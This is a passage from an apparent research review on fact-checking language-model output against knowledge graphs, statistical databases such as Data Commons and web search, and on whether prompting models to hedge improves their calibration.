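With coverage this low, most flagged claims will be ones the graph can't decide. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, 900 of them true, and the graph can decide a third of the true claims and a third of the false ones. A faultless checker would contradict 33 of the 100 false claims and return *not found* for the other 67, as well as for 600 true claims. About 90% of the claims marked *not found* would be true, the same share as among all the model's claims, so the verdict wouldn't help a reader tell true claims from false ones.

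Models might make more mistakes on obscure subjects, so a thin entry in the knowledge graph may be a slight reason to doubt a claim. *Beyond Questions* offers a rough test of this. It compared models' triples with Wikipedia and up to 20 web documents per subject, and grouped the subjects by their number of Wikidata statements. For GPT-5.4, 76% of triples had support when the subject had fewer than 20 statements, and 79% when it had 50 or more. For DeepSeek V3.2, a weaker model, the shares were 51% and 63%. A thin entry is therefore a weak warning sign, at least for GPT-5.4.

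All of this assumes that the checker distinguishes claims that are *not found* from claims that are *contradicted*. Language models tend to confuse the two, so *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) gave its checking model a strict rule with three worked examples. The model could reject a claim only if the evidence contained a statement incompatible with it, such as a different founding year.

More evidence reduces the number of undecided claims but doesn't eliminate them. Across the 20 models in *Beyond Questions*, 24% of triples remained undecided even with Wikipedia and the web documents. Sometimes the search missed the right passage, and sometimes the triple was more specific than the retrieved passages. For example, a model placed a college in Rajarhat, but the passages mentioned only Kolkata, the city that Rajarhat belongs to. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a later paper on the same project as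 *LLMpedia*, looked for web evidence on subjects beyond Wikipedia. It found no usable evidence for 28% of them under strict rules about sources.

### DataGemma and the coverage of statistics

A graph should be better at checking numbers than the colour of a lake, because official bodies publish numbers in a regular form. Google tested this with DataGemma, which connects its small open Gemma models to Data Commons. *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions. One prints a stored statistic beside the model's own so the reader can compare them. The other looks up data before answering.

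For the side-by-side version, the researchers trained Gemma on about 400 example answers. Whenever the model writes a statistic, it also writes a plain-English question that the statistic should answer, naming the place, the measure and usually the date. A separate program picks out the places and measures in the question, matches them to identifiers in Data Commons, and fits them into a standard query such as "How many XX in YY". If Data Commons returns a value, the reader sees that value and its source alongside the model's number.

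Radhakrishnan and colleagues wrote 101 test queries, 96 of which called for statistics. Because one answer can contain many statistics, they judged each returned value separately. The two models have about 7 billion and 27 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

| | 7B model (366 values) | 27B model (114 values) |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value right | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Model's own value right | 4.9% | 16.7% |
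| Both right | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Both wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |

(The figures leave about 7% of the values unaccounted for, which is also the share for which the model had asked an irrelevant question.)

When only one of the two numbers was right, it was the Data Commons number about 95% of the time for the smaller Gemma model and 88% for the larger. A reader who always trusted Data Commons would therefore be right much more often than one who always trusted Gemma, but would still be wrong about four times in ten.

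Most of the wrong stored values came from the lookup, because Data Commons often returned a related statistic when it didn't have the one in the model's query. This is more dangerous than an empty result, because a reader who sees two different numbers will naturally assume that the one with an official source is correct.

It is less clear how often a lookup returned anything. Radhakrishnan and colleagues write that only 23–24% of the model's questions got a response, but their tables list 366 values from 793 questions for the smaller model (46%) and 114 from 407 for the larger (28%). They don't explain why the text and tables differ. If the tables are right, a question led to a correct stored value 27% of the time with the smaller model and 16% with the larger.

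Queries most often returned nothing because Data Commons didn't have the data, which happened for 30% of the smaller model's questions and 37% of the larger one's. The program misunderstood another 6% and 19%, respectively, and about 5% weren't about public statistics. Data Commons had over 180,000 kinds of statistic for the United States, far fewer for other wealthy countries and fewer still for the rest of the world. Many of the published example queries are about American places, so coverage would probably be lower for users elsewhere.

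The retrieval version had similar gaps. Gemma writes questions for Data Commons, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model, answers from the tables it returns. About 99% of the numbers in Gemini's answers matched the tables, but only 72–76% of the conclusions it drew from them were sound. Gemini used Data Commons statistics in only 24 or 29 of its 101 answers, depending on which Gemma model wrote the questions.

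People unfamiliar with the project preferred answers from DataGemma's side-by-side version to those of the ordinary models 62% of the time with the smaller model and 76% with the larger. When the retrieval version used Data Commons statistics, they preferred it in 92% of 24 cases and in all 29 cases with the larger Gemma. These preferences are weak evidence that the answers were more accurate. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that the training had led the models to write more statistics, which people seemed to like. A majority preferred the smaller model's answers even though its own statistics were almost always wrong.

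### Data Commons since DataGemma

In September 2025, Google made Data Commons available to AI systems in general by releasing a server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI agents to outside data. *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* (Shah, 2025) lists reducing hallucinations as one of the aims. The first application, built with the ONE Campaign, searches tens of millions of figures on health financing. *Announcing the Data Commons Gemini CLI extension* describes an extension for Google's command-line tool that lets users compare values from Data Commons with web search results. Developers had to run the server themselves until February 2026, when Google began hosting it for free (Moscoe, 2026, *Access public data insights faster*).

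Coverage outside the United States may be improving. In September 2026, the United Nations launched its own version of Data Commons, which AI agents can query directly. Сизов (2026), in *ООН звертається до Google, щоб підготувати свої глобальні дані для агентів ШІ*, reports that 26 UN bodies have committed to it and that nearly 20 had data in it at launch. The UN aims to move 80% of its statistical datasets there by 2027.

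Loupia (2026), in *L'ONU s'allie à Google pour préparer ses données mondiales*, also reports a UNICEF test that accompanied the launch. Six models answered questions about global development from memory and averaged 21.2% accuracy over more than 133,000 answers. About three in five answers contained no usable number, often because the model declined to give one. If the 21.2% counts all the answers, roughly half of the numbers the models did give were right. The models were already old by then; the newest were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The test shows why a lookup would be useful, but not how often the new service returns the right figure.

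### Can a graph's existing facts fill its gaps?

Instead of waiting for someone to enter a missing fact, a program can estimate how likely it is from the facts around it. Ciampaglia, Shiralkar and colleagues (2015), in *Computational fact checking from knowledge networks*, did this by looking for short paths. They built a graph from DBpedia with 3 million entities and about 23 million links. A claim that matches a direct link scores 1. For any other claim, the program looks for a path between the two entities and computes:

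score = 1 ÷ (1 + the sum of log *k* over the entities in between)

Here *k* is the number of facts in which an entity appears. With natural logarithms, a path through a single entity with 10 facts scores 0.30, and a path through one with 100,000 facts scores 0.08. The score falls as *k* grows because two people linked to the United States have little in common, while two people linked to the same small laboratory probably have a real connection. A claim gets the score of its best path.

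To test the method, Ciampaglia and colleagues removed the direct links for a set of true statements and mixed these with false ones such as "Rome is the capital of India". They then measured how often a true statement scored higher than a false one, where guessing would give 50%. True statements scored higher 95% of the time for the directors of Oscar-winning films, 98% for the spouses of US presidents and 95% for national capitals, but only 61% for the capitals of US states. On less famous facts, about people's degrees and the institutions they belonged to, the scores correlated only weakly with human judgments (0.17 and 0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

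The method ignores the relation stated in a claim, so it would give the same score to "Nicolas Chopin was Frédéric's father" and "Nicolas Chopin was Frédéric's son." It also leaves out dates and measurements, so it couldn't check when Nicolas was born.

Link prediction takes the relation into account. In a simple version, a program learns an embedding for every entity and every relation, adjusting them until the subject's embedding plus the relation's is close to the object's. To judge a missing triple, it checks how close the sum is to the object's embedding. The program needs false examples to learn from, and a graph normally contains none. Razniewski and colleagues note that researchers often make them by altering true statements. In an incomplete graph, some of the altered statements may also be true.

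SHARP, the triple-checking method from the previous section, misjudged roughly a fifth to a quarter of the triples when it used no outside text. This gives some idea of how well a graph can be used to check facts it doesn't contain.

None of these methods should turn *not found* into *supported*. A supporting triple is a record of the claim itself, which someone entered or a program extracted from a source, whereas a high plausibility score shows only that the claim resembles facts in the graph. Resemblance is a poor test of a language model's claims, because the model's errors usually resemble facts too. In an example from *Beyond Questions*, GPT-5.4 attributed the Donald L. Conner House to the architect Bruce Goff and placed it in Norman, Oklahoma. Both claims were false, but Goff taught architecture in Norman, so a path-based program would find a close connection between him and the town.

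Plausibility also helps least where models most need checking. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a link predictor has the same trouble with them as a language model. It might infer from Frédéric's birth in 1810 that his father was born in the later 18th century, but it couldn't tell April 1771 from June 1771. A low plausibility score is more useful, since it can flag a claim as unlikely as Jeff Bezos winning a Grammy.

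Adding a second graph avoids this weakness, because any new match is a real record. The gain depends on how much the two graphs overlap. If each can decide a third of the claims, together they can decide between one third and two thirds. Wikidata and DBpedia share so much material with Wikipedia that combining them would probably give a result near the bottom of that range. Wikidata and Data Commons overlap much less. Dammu and colleagues also suggest adding specialised graphs for subjects that Wikidata doesn't suit, such as everyday common sense.

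The GPT-4.1 graph would fill more gaps than any of these, since more than half of its entities aren't in Wikidata. But about a fifth of its triples are false.

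## What should a system do when the graph does not support a claim?

With coverage as low as ClaimVer's, most flags fall on claims that the graph neither supports nor contradicts, and most of those claims are probably true. Deleting every flagged claim would remove many more true statements than false ones. The right response depends on why the checker flagged the claim and how much harm a mistake would do.

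### Matching the response to the reason for the flag

A system has five ways to respond to a flag:

- Add a caveat. This costs almost nothing and keeps the claim, but the reader still doesn't know whether it is true.
- Search further, in a second graph or on the web. This may settle the claim, but it takes time and money.
- Correct the text with the graph's value, as KGR does. The reader gets a clean answer, but an error in the graph can turn a true statement into a false one.
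- Show both values, as DataGemma does with statistics. This hides nothing, but the reader has to choose between them.
- Withhold the claim. This prevents harm from false statements but also loses true ones.

If the claim is *not found*, the system has no value from the graph to replace it with or show beside it. The system can then only search, add a caveat or withhold the claim.

Sometimes a checker finds nothing because it couldn't match a name to an entry in the graph, so it never retrieved the relevant triples. It should report this separately from *not found*, because the graph may well contain the fact. An Amazon Web Services (AWS) product that translates sentences into formal logic makes a similar distinction. It marks a low-confidence translation as ambiguous and gives no verdict on it, according to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*. For an unlinked name,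 the easiest remedy is to have the model rewrite the sentence with a fuller name and then check it again.

A *contradicted* claim needs more thought because two values can differ for several reasons. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) sorts disagreements between search results into types and recommends a different response to each. If two sources differ only in detail, such as "April 1912" and a full date in that month, the model should combine them. The categories in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) include outdated information and misinformation. If the graph's value is clearly newer, the system can correct the text. If the graph's value may be out of date, as with Roku's headquarters, the system should search before changing anything.

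When nothing explains why the model and the graph disagree, showing both values is usually safer than choosing one. In the earlier example, the model is 95% accurate and the graph is 97% accurate. When they disagree, the graph is right about 62% of the time, the model 36%, and neither 2%, so a rule that always preferred the graph would be wrong in more than a third of these cases. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) argues against such fixed rules. Its method attaches a confidence to each fact the model states, keeps both sources in the answer, and represents the developer's trust in the outside source as an explicit number. Automatic correction makes more sense for relations that a developer has measured and found to be almost always right in the graph, as river mouths seem to be in Wikidata.

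If a claim needs to be withheld, it is best for the program to delete the sentence rather than rely on the model to leave it out. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information and offered "Can't be answered" as an option. Most of them still chose an answer in the majority of cases, although they had too little information to resolve the conflict.

### Wording the instruction and the caveat

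The model needs the checker's findings and instructions for acting on them. One prompt in *ConflictScore* (2026) gives a model its original claim and the details of the conflict, with instructions to consider the quality, recency and credibility of the sources. This leaves the decision to the model. The invented instructions below are narrower and apply to a draft that gives Nicolas Chopin's date of birth as 17 June 1771.

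| Reason for the flag | Instruction to the model | Wording for the reader |
|---|---|---|
| *Contradicted* | "Wikidata gives 15 April 1771. State both dates and say which one comes from Wikidata. Do not choose between them." | "My first answer was 17 June 1771, but Wikidata gives 15 April 1771." |
| *Not found* | "Wikidata has no date of birth for this person. This does not mean the date is wrong. Search the web. If you find no reliable source, keep the date and say that it is unconfirmed." | "I could not confirm this date in Wikidata or on the web." |
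| Entity not linked | "The checker could not tell which Chopin you mean. Use the full name and change nothing else." | If the second attempt also fails: "This date has not been checked." |

A system that uses "could not confirm" and "has not been checked" interchangeably misinforms the reader about how much checking it did. Telling the model only that "this claim failed verification" is worse, because the model may delete or alter a true statement for which Wikidata has no entry.

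### FLEEK's rule for choosing

FLEEK, the 2023 tool from Apple and the University of Michigan, is a complete system for checking a language model's answer to a user's question, or any other text the user pastes in. It splits the text into triples and turns each one into a question whose answer should be the triple's object. It sends the question to a knowledge graph and a web search engine, then substitutes each answer into the original triple. A language model judges whether the resulting triple supports the claim.

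The verdict depends on how many answers come from the graph:

- If the graph returns a single value, that value decides the matter. FLEEK labels the claim "strongly supported" if the value supports it and "questionable" if not.
- If the graph returns a list or nothing, FLEEK also considers answers from the top web passages, for instance the first five. One supporting answer from either source is enough for "likely supported". Otherwise, the claim is "questionable".

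FLEEK therefore uses the web only to fill gaps in the graph, so the web can't correct the graph's errors. If the graph gave Los Gatos as Roku's only headquarters, FLEEK would label San Jose questionable without consulting the web. The rule treats a single value as a complete answer, much like the local closed-world assumption, so FLEEK can reject a true claim that almost any web page would confirm. The rule is lenient with web evidence, since one supporting passage outweighs any number of conflicting ones.

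FLEEK highlights each claim in a colour that shows its label. Clicking a highlight opens the evidence, with links to any web sources, so the reader can inspect it before accepting the label. In Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' example, "United States is in North America and has 51 states", the two claims get different colours, whereas a checker that judged whole sentences would reject both.

When the user clicks "Revise", FLEEK then suggests corrections. It replaces the object of the questionable triple with the one from the evidence, for example by changing Taylor Swift's age from 30 to 33, and tries to leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. If the sources disagree, it can offer several revisions. The user decides whether to accept one, which makes FLEEK safer than a system that corrects text automatically.

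FLEEK labels a claim "questionable" both when evidence contradicts it and when no evidence is found. This is FLEEK's main weakness as a guide to action, because only a contradicted claim comes with a value that could replace it. The reader has to open the evidence to find out which case applies.

### How well FLEEK worked

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tested FLEEK on two small sets, each labelled by one person: GPT-3's answers to 50 questions, and 50 Wikipedia sentences altered by replacing a linked entity with another of the same type. They gave FLEEK credit for a claim only if it found the right words in the text, gave the right label and cited valid evidence.

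With GPT-3 as its language model, FLEEK had an F1 score of 82.0 on the answers and 84.5 on the Wikipedia sentences. With Vicuna, a smaller open model, the scores were 72.8 and 69.7. The results for questionable claims matter more here, since these are the flags:

| GPT-3 version, questionable claims only | GPT-3's answers | Altered Wikipedia sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that were right | 67% | 88% |
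| Share of questionable claims found | 100% | 69% |

The perfect score in the table is limited evidence because it may be based on only ten questionable claims, a number that would fit the published percentages. A third of the flags on GPT-3's answers were wrong, so automatically correcting flagged claims would be risky.

FLEEK's suggested revisions were right 72.7% of the time on average. Of the wrong ones, 54.1% resulted from mistakes earlier in the process, such as a badly extracted triple or a wrong verdict. In a sample of 30 faulty decisions, fact extraction accounted for about 49% of the errors. A better rule for responding to flags would therefore have prevented only some of the errors. The sample comes from the version of FLEEK that runs on GPT-3, a 2020 model, and newer models may make fewer extraction errors.

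### Separating errors from gaps

In 2026, Dolci and colleagues proposed a framework that separates the cases that FLEEK merges. An "orchestrator" first decides whether the text needs checking. A short story doesn't, and a political discussion needs checking more for bias and missing viewpoints than for facts. The system splits factual text into claims and compares them with one or more graphs. It adds a source to each supported claim, corrects claims that conflict with the graph, and warns the reader about claims it can neither confirm nor refute.

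For undecided claims, Dolci and colleagues also want a plausibility score based on how well the claim fits the facts already in the graph. The score could help decide which claims to look up first, but a model's false claims are often plausible too. The framework would also measure how far a wrong claim is from the truth, so naming a neighbouring town would be a smaller error than naming another continent.

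Dolci and colleagues have proposed these modules but not yet built or tested them, so the paper has no evidence that the separate responses work better than FLEEK's single label.

### Searching the graph first and the web second

*Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval* (Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Technical University of Munich that offers firmer evidence on the decision to search further. The system first checks each claim against DBpedia. It fetches the triples one step from the claim's entities, keeps the five most relevant, and prompts a language model for a verdict. If the model can't reach one, it writes three to five web queries, and the system selects the five best snippets from up to 100 results.

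The table gives the results on 1,000 FEVER claims, all with GPT-4o mini as the language model.

| Evidence | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the model's memory) | 0.826 | 0.790 | 0.801 |
| DBpedia only | 0.944 | 0.734 | 0.826 |
| Web only | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.909 |
| DBpedia, then the web | 0.920 | 0.916 | 0.917 |

DBpedia alone gave the most precise verdicts but left many claims undecided. Adding the web settled most of those claims. However, the combined system beat the web alone by less than one point, which could easily be chance with 1,000 claims. The best version scored 0.931 with a newer model, GPT-4.1 mini, but Kolli and colleagues don't report a web-only score for that model, so the improvement may not come from the graph.

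The clearer gain is fewer searches. In one configuration, the system needed the web for only about 23% of the claims, which would mean roughly 700 to 1,150 queries per 1,000 claims, compared with 3,000 to 5,000 if it searched for every claim. This share is probably low because FEVER's claims come from Wikipedia, which is also DBpedia's source. In one of the published examples, the deciding "triple" is DBpedia's abstract of *Black Mirror*, which is text taken from Wikipedia. With ClaimVer's coverage, about two thirds of the claims would need a web search.

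The system also has no good way to report that it found nothing. At the graph stage, the model can output "not enough info", but at the web stage its instructions allow only "supported" or "refuted". In their main test, Kolli and colleagues left out every claim that FEVER labels as undecidable. When they included these claims, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 70.2%.

Some of FEVER's labels may be the cause, since the web can settle claims that FEVER's Wikipedia evidence couldn't. Two people reviewed 150 supposedly undecidable claims for which the system had found evidence. For over 70% of the claims, at least one reviewer considered the evidence sufficient. But the two often disagreed, and a real chatbot will make some claims that no web page settles. A system with a web fallback should keep *not found* as a possible final verdict, because otherwise it will present guesses as findings.

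### Would web search be enough on its own?

These results support the objection that, if the web alone does almost as well, a developer could leave out the graph and avoid entity linking, formal queries and outdated triples.

On AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims with evidence from the web, Gong and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 63.4% with the graph alone, 72.4% with the web alone and 73.2% with their full system, which combines the two. A simpler combination, in which the model couldn't choose its next step, scored 69.4%, lower than the web alone. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites comparisons in which ordinary text search matches or beats graph methods on questions that need one fact.

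The graph does seem to help with claims that connect several facts, as those comparisons also found. On HOVER, whose claims draw on up to four Wikipedia articles, Gong and colleagues' web-only version scored 66.2%. Their full system scored higher, although they give two different figures for it, 69.8% and 72.8%. The gain may come partly from the guided search and its tuned instructions rather than the graph.

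Defenders of graphs can also point to advantages that accuracy scores don't measure, such as stability. A saved copy of Wikidata returns the same triples for the same query every time, so a developer who changes the checker can rerun a test and know that the evidence hasn't changed. Web results change from day to day. This argument is weaker for a checker that queries live Wikidata, which anyone can edit.

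Verdicts based on the graph are also easier to trace to their evidence than verdicts based on web search. A reader can see at a glance how a triple such as (Arya Stark, creator, George R. R. Martin) confirms a claim, while web evidence often requires an inference. Kolli and colleagues' system rejected the claim that Eric Trump's father "is banned from ever becoming president" because a news snippet called him President-Elect. The conclusion is reasonable, but the snippet doesn't mention eligibility, so the reader has to trust the model's reasoning. However, a web page usually gives context that a triple leaves out.

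Whether a graph search saves resources depends on the kind of search. Kolli and colleagues' one-step lookup makes a web search unnecessary for most claims, but Gong and colleagues' guided search can take 21 model calls for a single claim, which may well use more resources than searching the web.

The graph is a useful quick first check for relations it covers well that have a single stable value, such as date of birth, and for claims that require several linked facts. For most other claims, a system that can check only one source should use the web.

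### When is another check worth its cost?

Not every flag deserves a search. A system should verify a claim further when:

chance of error × share of errors the check catches × harm of an error > cost of the check

Suppose a chatbot gives a birth date for Nicolas Chopin and the graph has none. To use invented numbers, say the date has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a web search catches 80% of such errors and costs 2 cents, including the user's wait. If a wrong date in casual conversation would do 10 cents of harm, the search would prevent 0.1 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.8 cents of harm on average. That is less than the search costs, so the system should add a caveat instead. If a concert hall is about to print the date in a programme, and a mistake would cost $50 to fix, the search would save 0.1 × 0.8 × $50 = $4 on average, so the system should run it.

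Checking a claim against the graph changes the estimated chance that the claim is false. In the example of a 95% accurate model and a 97% accurate graph, 64% of the claims that the graph contradicts are false. If Wikidata contradicted the date, a search would be worth 0.64 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.1 cents even in casual conversation.

The rule also shows when to stop checking. If the concert hall's search turns up no problem, the chance of error falls to about 2%. A staff member who catches 95% of the remaining errors would then prevent about $1 of harm on average, but the five minutes of work would cost $2.50, so the check isn't worthwhile.

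False alarms add to the cost if the system acts on them. If the search wrongly rejects 5% of true dates, and the system prints a wrong "correction" for each, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.05 × $50 = $2.25. This cancels most of the search's $4 benefit. Showing the conflict to an editor instead would avoid that loss.

*Don't Pick a Winner* builds on Chow's 1970 rule that a system should withhold an answer when the expected harm from an error exceeds the harm from giving no answer. A system can therefore usually keep a doubtful birth date with a caveat, but it should remove a doubtful drug dose.

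Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, applies the idea of graded costs to reports written by teams of AI agents about technical failures. The system scores each report by its claims:

score = (supported + complementary) ÷ (supported + complementary + *not found* + *ρ* × *contradicted*)

"Complementary" claims add a valid perspective without conflicting with the others. Each claim has a weight, so a direct measurement counts for more than an inference, and *ρ* sets the penalty for contradictions. If the score is 0.80 or above, the system releases the report unchanged. Between 0.65 and 0.80, a model rewrites the summary, which takes one extra call. Below 0.65, the agents investigate again, which typically costs ten to a hundred times as much as a rewrite. After a fixed number of new investigations, the system releases the report with a warning.

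A report might have eight supported claims, one *not found* and two *contradicted*, all with equal weight. If *ρ* is 1, the score is 8 ÷ 11, or 0.73, and the system rewrites the summary. If *ρ* were 0, the score would be 8 ÷ 9, or 0.89, and the system would release the report with both contradictions in it. The average can still be high when one dangerous claim sits among many harmless ones, so a developer would need a separate rule for claims where an error could do serious harm.

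A system can also save money before it checks anything. Dolci and colleagues name computing cost as the main challenge for their framework and suggest querying the most promising graph first, such as a biomedical graph for a medical question. vLLM (2025), a project that develops software for running language models, describes a tool that sorts requests by whether they need fact-checking. For example, it would flag "When was Einstein born?" but not a request for a poem about autumn. The check takes about 125 milliseconds with 4,000 tokens of source text and 365 milliseconds with 16,000.

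### Checks sold by large AI companies

Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA offer ready-made checks for chatbot answers. According to their documentation, these checks use documents or rules that the developer supplies, not a general knowledge graph. They therefore test whether an answer agrees with a chosen source, which may be wrong.

Amazon has one check of each kind. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a check that compares each answer with supplied documents and scores it from 0 to 1. The developer sets a threshold and chooses whether the system blocks answers below it or only reports them. In the stricter of two versions, even a reasonable inference lowers the score if the documents don't state it.

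AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes Amazon's other check, which extracts formal rules from a policy document, such as a company's leave policy, and tests whether an answer follows from them. The check reports its findings without blocking the answer, so the developer's application can show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for clarification. The verdicts in AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningFinding* include "valid", "invalid" and "satisfiable", which roughly correspond to *supported*, *contradicted* and *not found*.

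The "mathematically rigorous guarantees" in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) cover only the logic. A language model still translates the sentences into formal logic, and the software ignores anything its rules have no variable for. AWS warns that it might accept "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if the rules have no variable for whether a note is fake.

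Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a check that compares an answer with up to 200 supplied passages in under half a second. The check returns an overall score and cites the passages that support each claim. It treats a whole sentence as one claim, so "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet", about the film *Titanic*, gets no citation even though Winslet was in the film. FLEEK avoids this problem by splitting sentences.

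Microsoft's check also uses supplied documents, and it can correct the answer automatically. *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (2024) introduced this feature, and Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* still labels it a preview. Automatic correction can drop important details. In one example, the answer gives an interest rate of 5%, but the source text is "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The corrected answer is "The interest rate is 4.5%", which omits the date and so presents an old figure as current.

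NVIDIA's check compares answers with retrieved passages. In the examples in *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking*, it runs only for certain kinds of question, which is one way to apply the cost rule.

OpenAI's check searches documents the developer has uploaded. It flags both contradicted and unsupported claims, but doesn't show which is which unless the developer turns on an optional explanation. OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* reports a test on 300 statements about company filings, half of which were contradicted or unsupported. When the default model, GPT-4.1-mini, caught 80% of these, 81% of its flags were right, which implies it also flagged about 19% of the acceptable statements. At those rates, if 10% of a chatbot's claims were contradicted or unsupported, more than two thirds of the flags would be false alarms.

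The median check took about seven seconds. At the same 80% catch rate, the share of flags that were correct fell from 85% with 1 MB of documents to 72% with 105 MB. If the checking model returns malformed output, the software returns an error message but marks the answer as not flagged. An application that ignored the message would treat the answer as having passed the check.

A developer could still use a knowledge graph with the document-based checks by writing its triples as sentences and supplying them as the source. The 50 or so triples that come with a typical FactKG claim would fit within Google's limit of 200 passages. The developer would still have to link the entities and fetch the right triples.

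## Does asking a model for caveats improve its calibration?

The easiest way to get caveats, without checking anything against a graph or the web, is for a developer to add a sentence to the model's instructions telling it to hedge when it is unsure. This brings the model's wording somewhat closer to its own confidence, but in most tests it barely improves how well the wording reflects whether the claims are correct.

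### Two kinds of calibration and their measures

The calibration discussed so far, which depends on how often a model is right, is factual calibration. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator groups statements by stated confidence, often in ten bands of equal width, and computes:

ECE = sum over all groups of (group's share of the statements) × |share that are true − average stated confidence|

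Suppose a model makes 100 statements. It gives 50 of them a confidence of 90%, and 40 of those (80%) are true. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 60%, and 30 of those (60%) are true. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05, where zero is perfect. If the model hedges in words, the evaluator must first convert the words to numbers, for instance by asking readers what probability "probably" suggests.

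Faithful calibration leaves the truth out. It compares how certain a statement sounds, called its decisiveness, with the model's own confidence in it. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, score an answer with *N* assertions as follows:

*F* = 1 − (1 ÷ *N*) × sum of |decisiveness − confidence|

One of their example sentences is "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961." Suppose the first assertion has a decisiveness of 1.0 and the second has 0.5 because of "possibly". To estimate confidence, the researchers ask the model the same question 20 more times and have another model judge whether each new answer is consistent with each assertion. If all 20 agree that Obama is a politician and 18 agree on 1961, the confidence values are 1.0 and 0.9. The gap is 0 for the first assertion and 0.4 for the second, where "possibly" conveyed less confidence than the model had. The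 average gap is 0.2, so *F* is 0.8.

A language model also rates the decisiveness of each assertion from 0 to 1. Its ratings correlated at about 0.67 with human ratings of short hedged answers, so individual scores are rough.

To get one score for a whole test, the researchers sort answers into ten levels of confidence and weight each level equally. Otherwise, a model that was usually confident could score well just by always sounding certain. Under equal weighting, a model that always sounds completely certain scores 0.5, because its score at each level equals its confidence there. A model that said "it's about fifty-fifty" of everything would score 0.75, because its decisiveness of 0.5 is on average 0.25 away from its true confidence. A score below 0.75 is therefore not enough to show that the caveats are on the right claims.

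### What a plain request achieves

MetaFaith is both a test and a method. For the test, Liu, Yona and colleagues ran 16 models, all now old, on ten datasets of trivia, science, mathematics and other questions. They compared the models' answers when the prompt didn't ask them to express uncertainty with their answers to four short requests to do so. One request told the model to hedge precisely if it was uncertain, and another told it to convey its confidence "as a human would".

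When they weren't asked for caveats, the models wrote almost everything in a decisive tone, even when their repeated answers disagreed. Their average summary scores were between 0.36 and 0.54. Asking for caveats raised the scores by up to 0.2. The wording of the request made little difference overall, though different versions worked best for different models.

Much of the mismatch remained. Even when told to hedge, GPT-4o mini named A. R. Rahman as the producer of the film *Yuva* without any caveat, although its confidence by repeated sampling was only 0.40. (The producers include Mani Ratnam.) For 14 of the 16 models, average confidence and average decisiveness had no statistically significant correlation across tests. In other words, a model didn't reliably hedge more on the kinds of question where its answers varied more.

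More elaborate requests helped a little. Liu, Yona and colleagues tried 12 of them on five of the models, including worked examples, a shy personality, a promised reward, and a light bulb whose brightness stood for confidence. The best scored up to 0.08 higher than the plain request, and none worked well everywhere.

### MetaFaith's prompts

The MetaFaith method uses one language model to write instructions for another. The researchers gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a master prompt asking for system instructions, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. The instructions drew on the psychology of metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. One version told the model to reflect on its confidence before answering. Another told it that it was very good at sensing its own uncertainty. A third added a list of phrases with the probabilities people attach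 to them, such as "highly likely" (0.87), "probably" (0.69) and "unlikely" (0.21).

The third version worked best. Across the 14 models tested, average scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.60 with a plain request and from 0.63 to 0.69 with this version. The open model Tulu3-70B had the largest relative gain, 61%, rising from 0.39 to 0.63. The same instructions worked on all ten datasets, and 20 variants of them gave similar results.

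Much of the gain seems to come from the list of phrases. In a separate test on PopQA, a set of questions about people and works, many of them obscure, the list alone produced between half and three quarters of the improvement for four models. Telling the models they had a talent for metacognition added the rest, about 0.03 to 0.07.

Single datasets also affect the averages. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 0.00 to 0.68 on HaluEval, which asks whether a proposed answer contains a hallucination, and that increase accounts for more than half of its average gain over the plain request.

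Three graduate students then compared sets of answers to 120 items and preferred MetaFaith's to those from a plain request 83% of the time. They judged which set expressed uncertainty in a more helpful, informative and reliable way, and were told to disregard whether the answers were correct.

### Why faithful answers can still be wrong

The 61% and 83% figures don't measure correctness, so they are not evidence that MetaFaith made answers more accurate. If GPT-4o mini had named A. R. Rahman in all 20 repeated answers, its flat statement would have received a perfect *F* of 1.0 despite being false. The researchers measured accuracy separately and found that, compared with a plain request, it fell for some models and rose for others, with changes ranging from −4 to +8 percentage points.

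Improving one kind of calibration doesn't necessarily improve the other, and can make it worse. Liu, Yona and colleagues combined the plain request with three methods designed for factual calibration. Temperature scaling made little difference on most tests, but with the other two methods, faithfulness scores fell from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29.

For someone reading a birth date, factual calibration matters more than faithful calibration. Faithful calibration is still useful if a model's repeated answers vary more when it is wrong, because hedging that reflects this variation would then point to the likely errors. Such hedging can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time.

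### Caveats on everything

A model can also hedge without telling the reader which claims are doubtful. Suppose an answer makes ten claims about Frédéric Chopin and ends with "some of these details may be inaccurate". The warning is probably true and looks cautious, but the reader still has to check all ten claims.

Good calibration doesn't rule this out. Imagine two models that each make 100 claims, 80 of them true:

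- The first puts "probably" on every claim, and readers take this to mean 80%.
- The second states 50 claims flatly, all of them true. It puts "possibly" on the other 50, which readers take to mean 60%, and 30 of these are true.

Both models have an ECE of zero, but to find the 20 errors, a reader has to check 100 claims from the first model and only 50 from the second.

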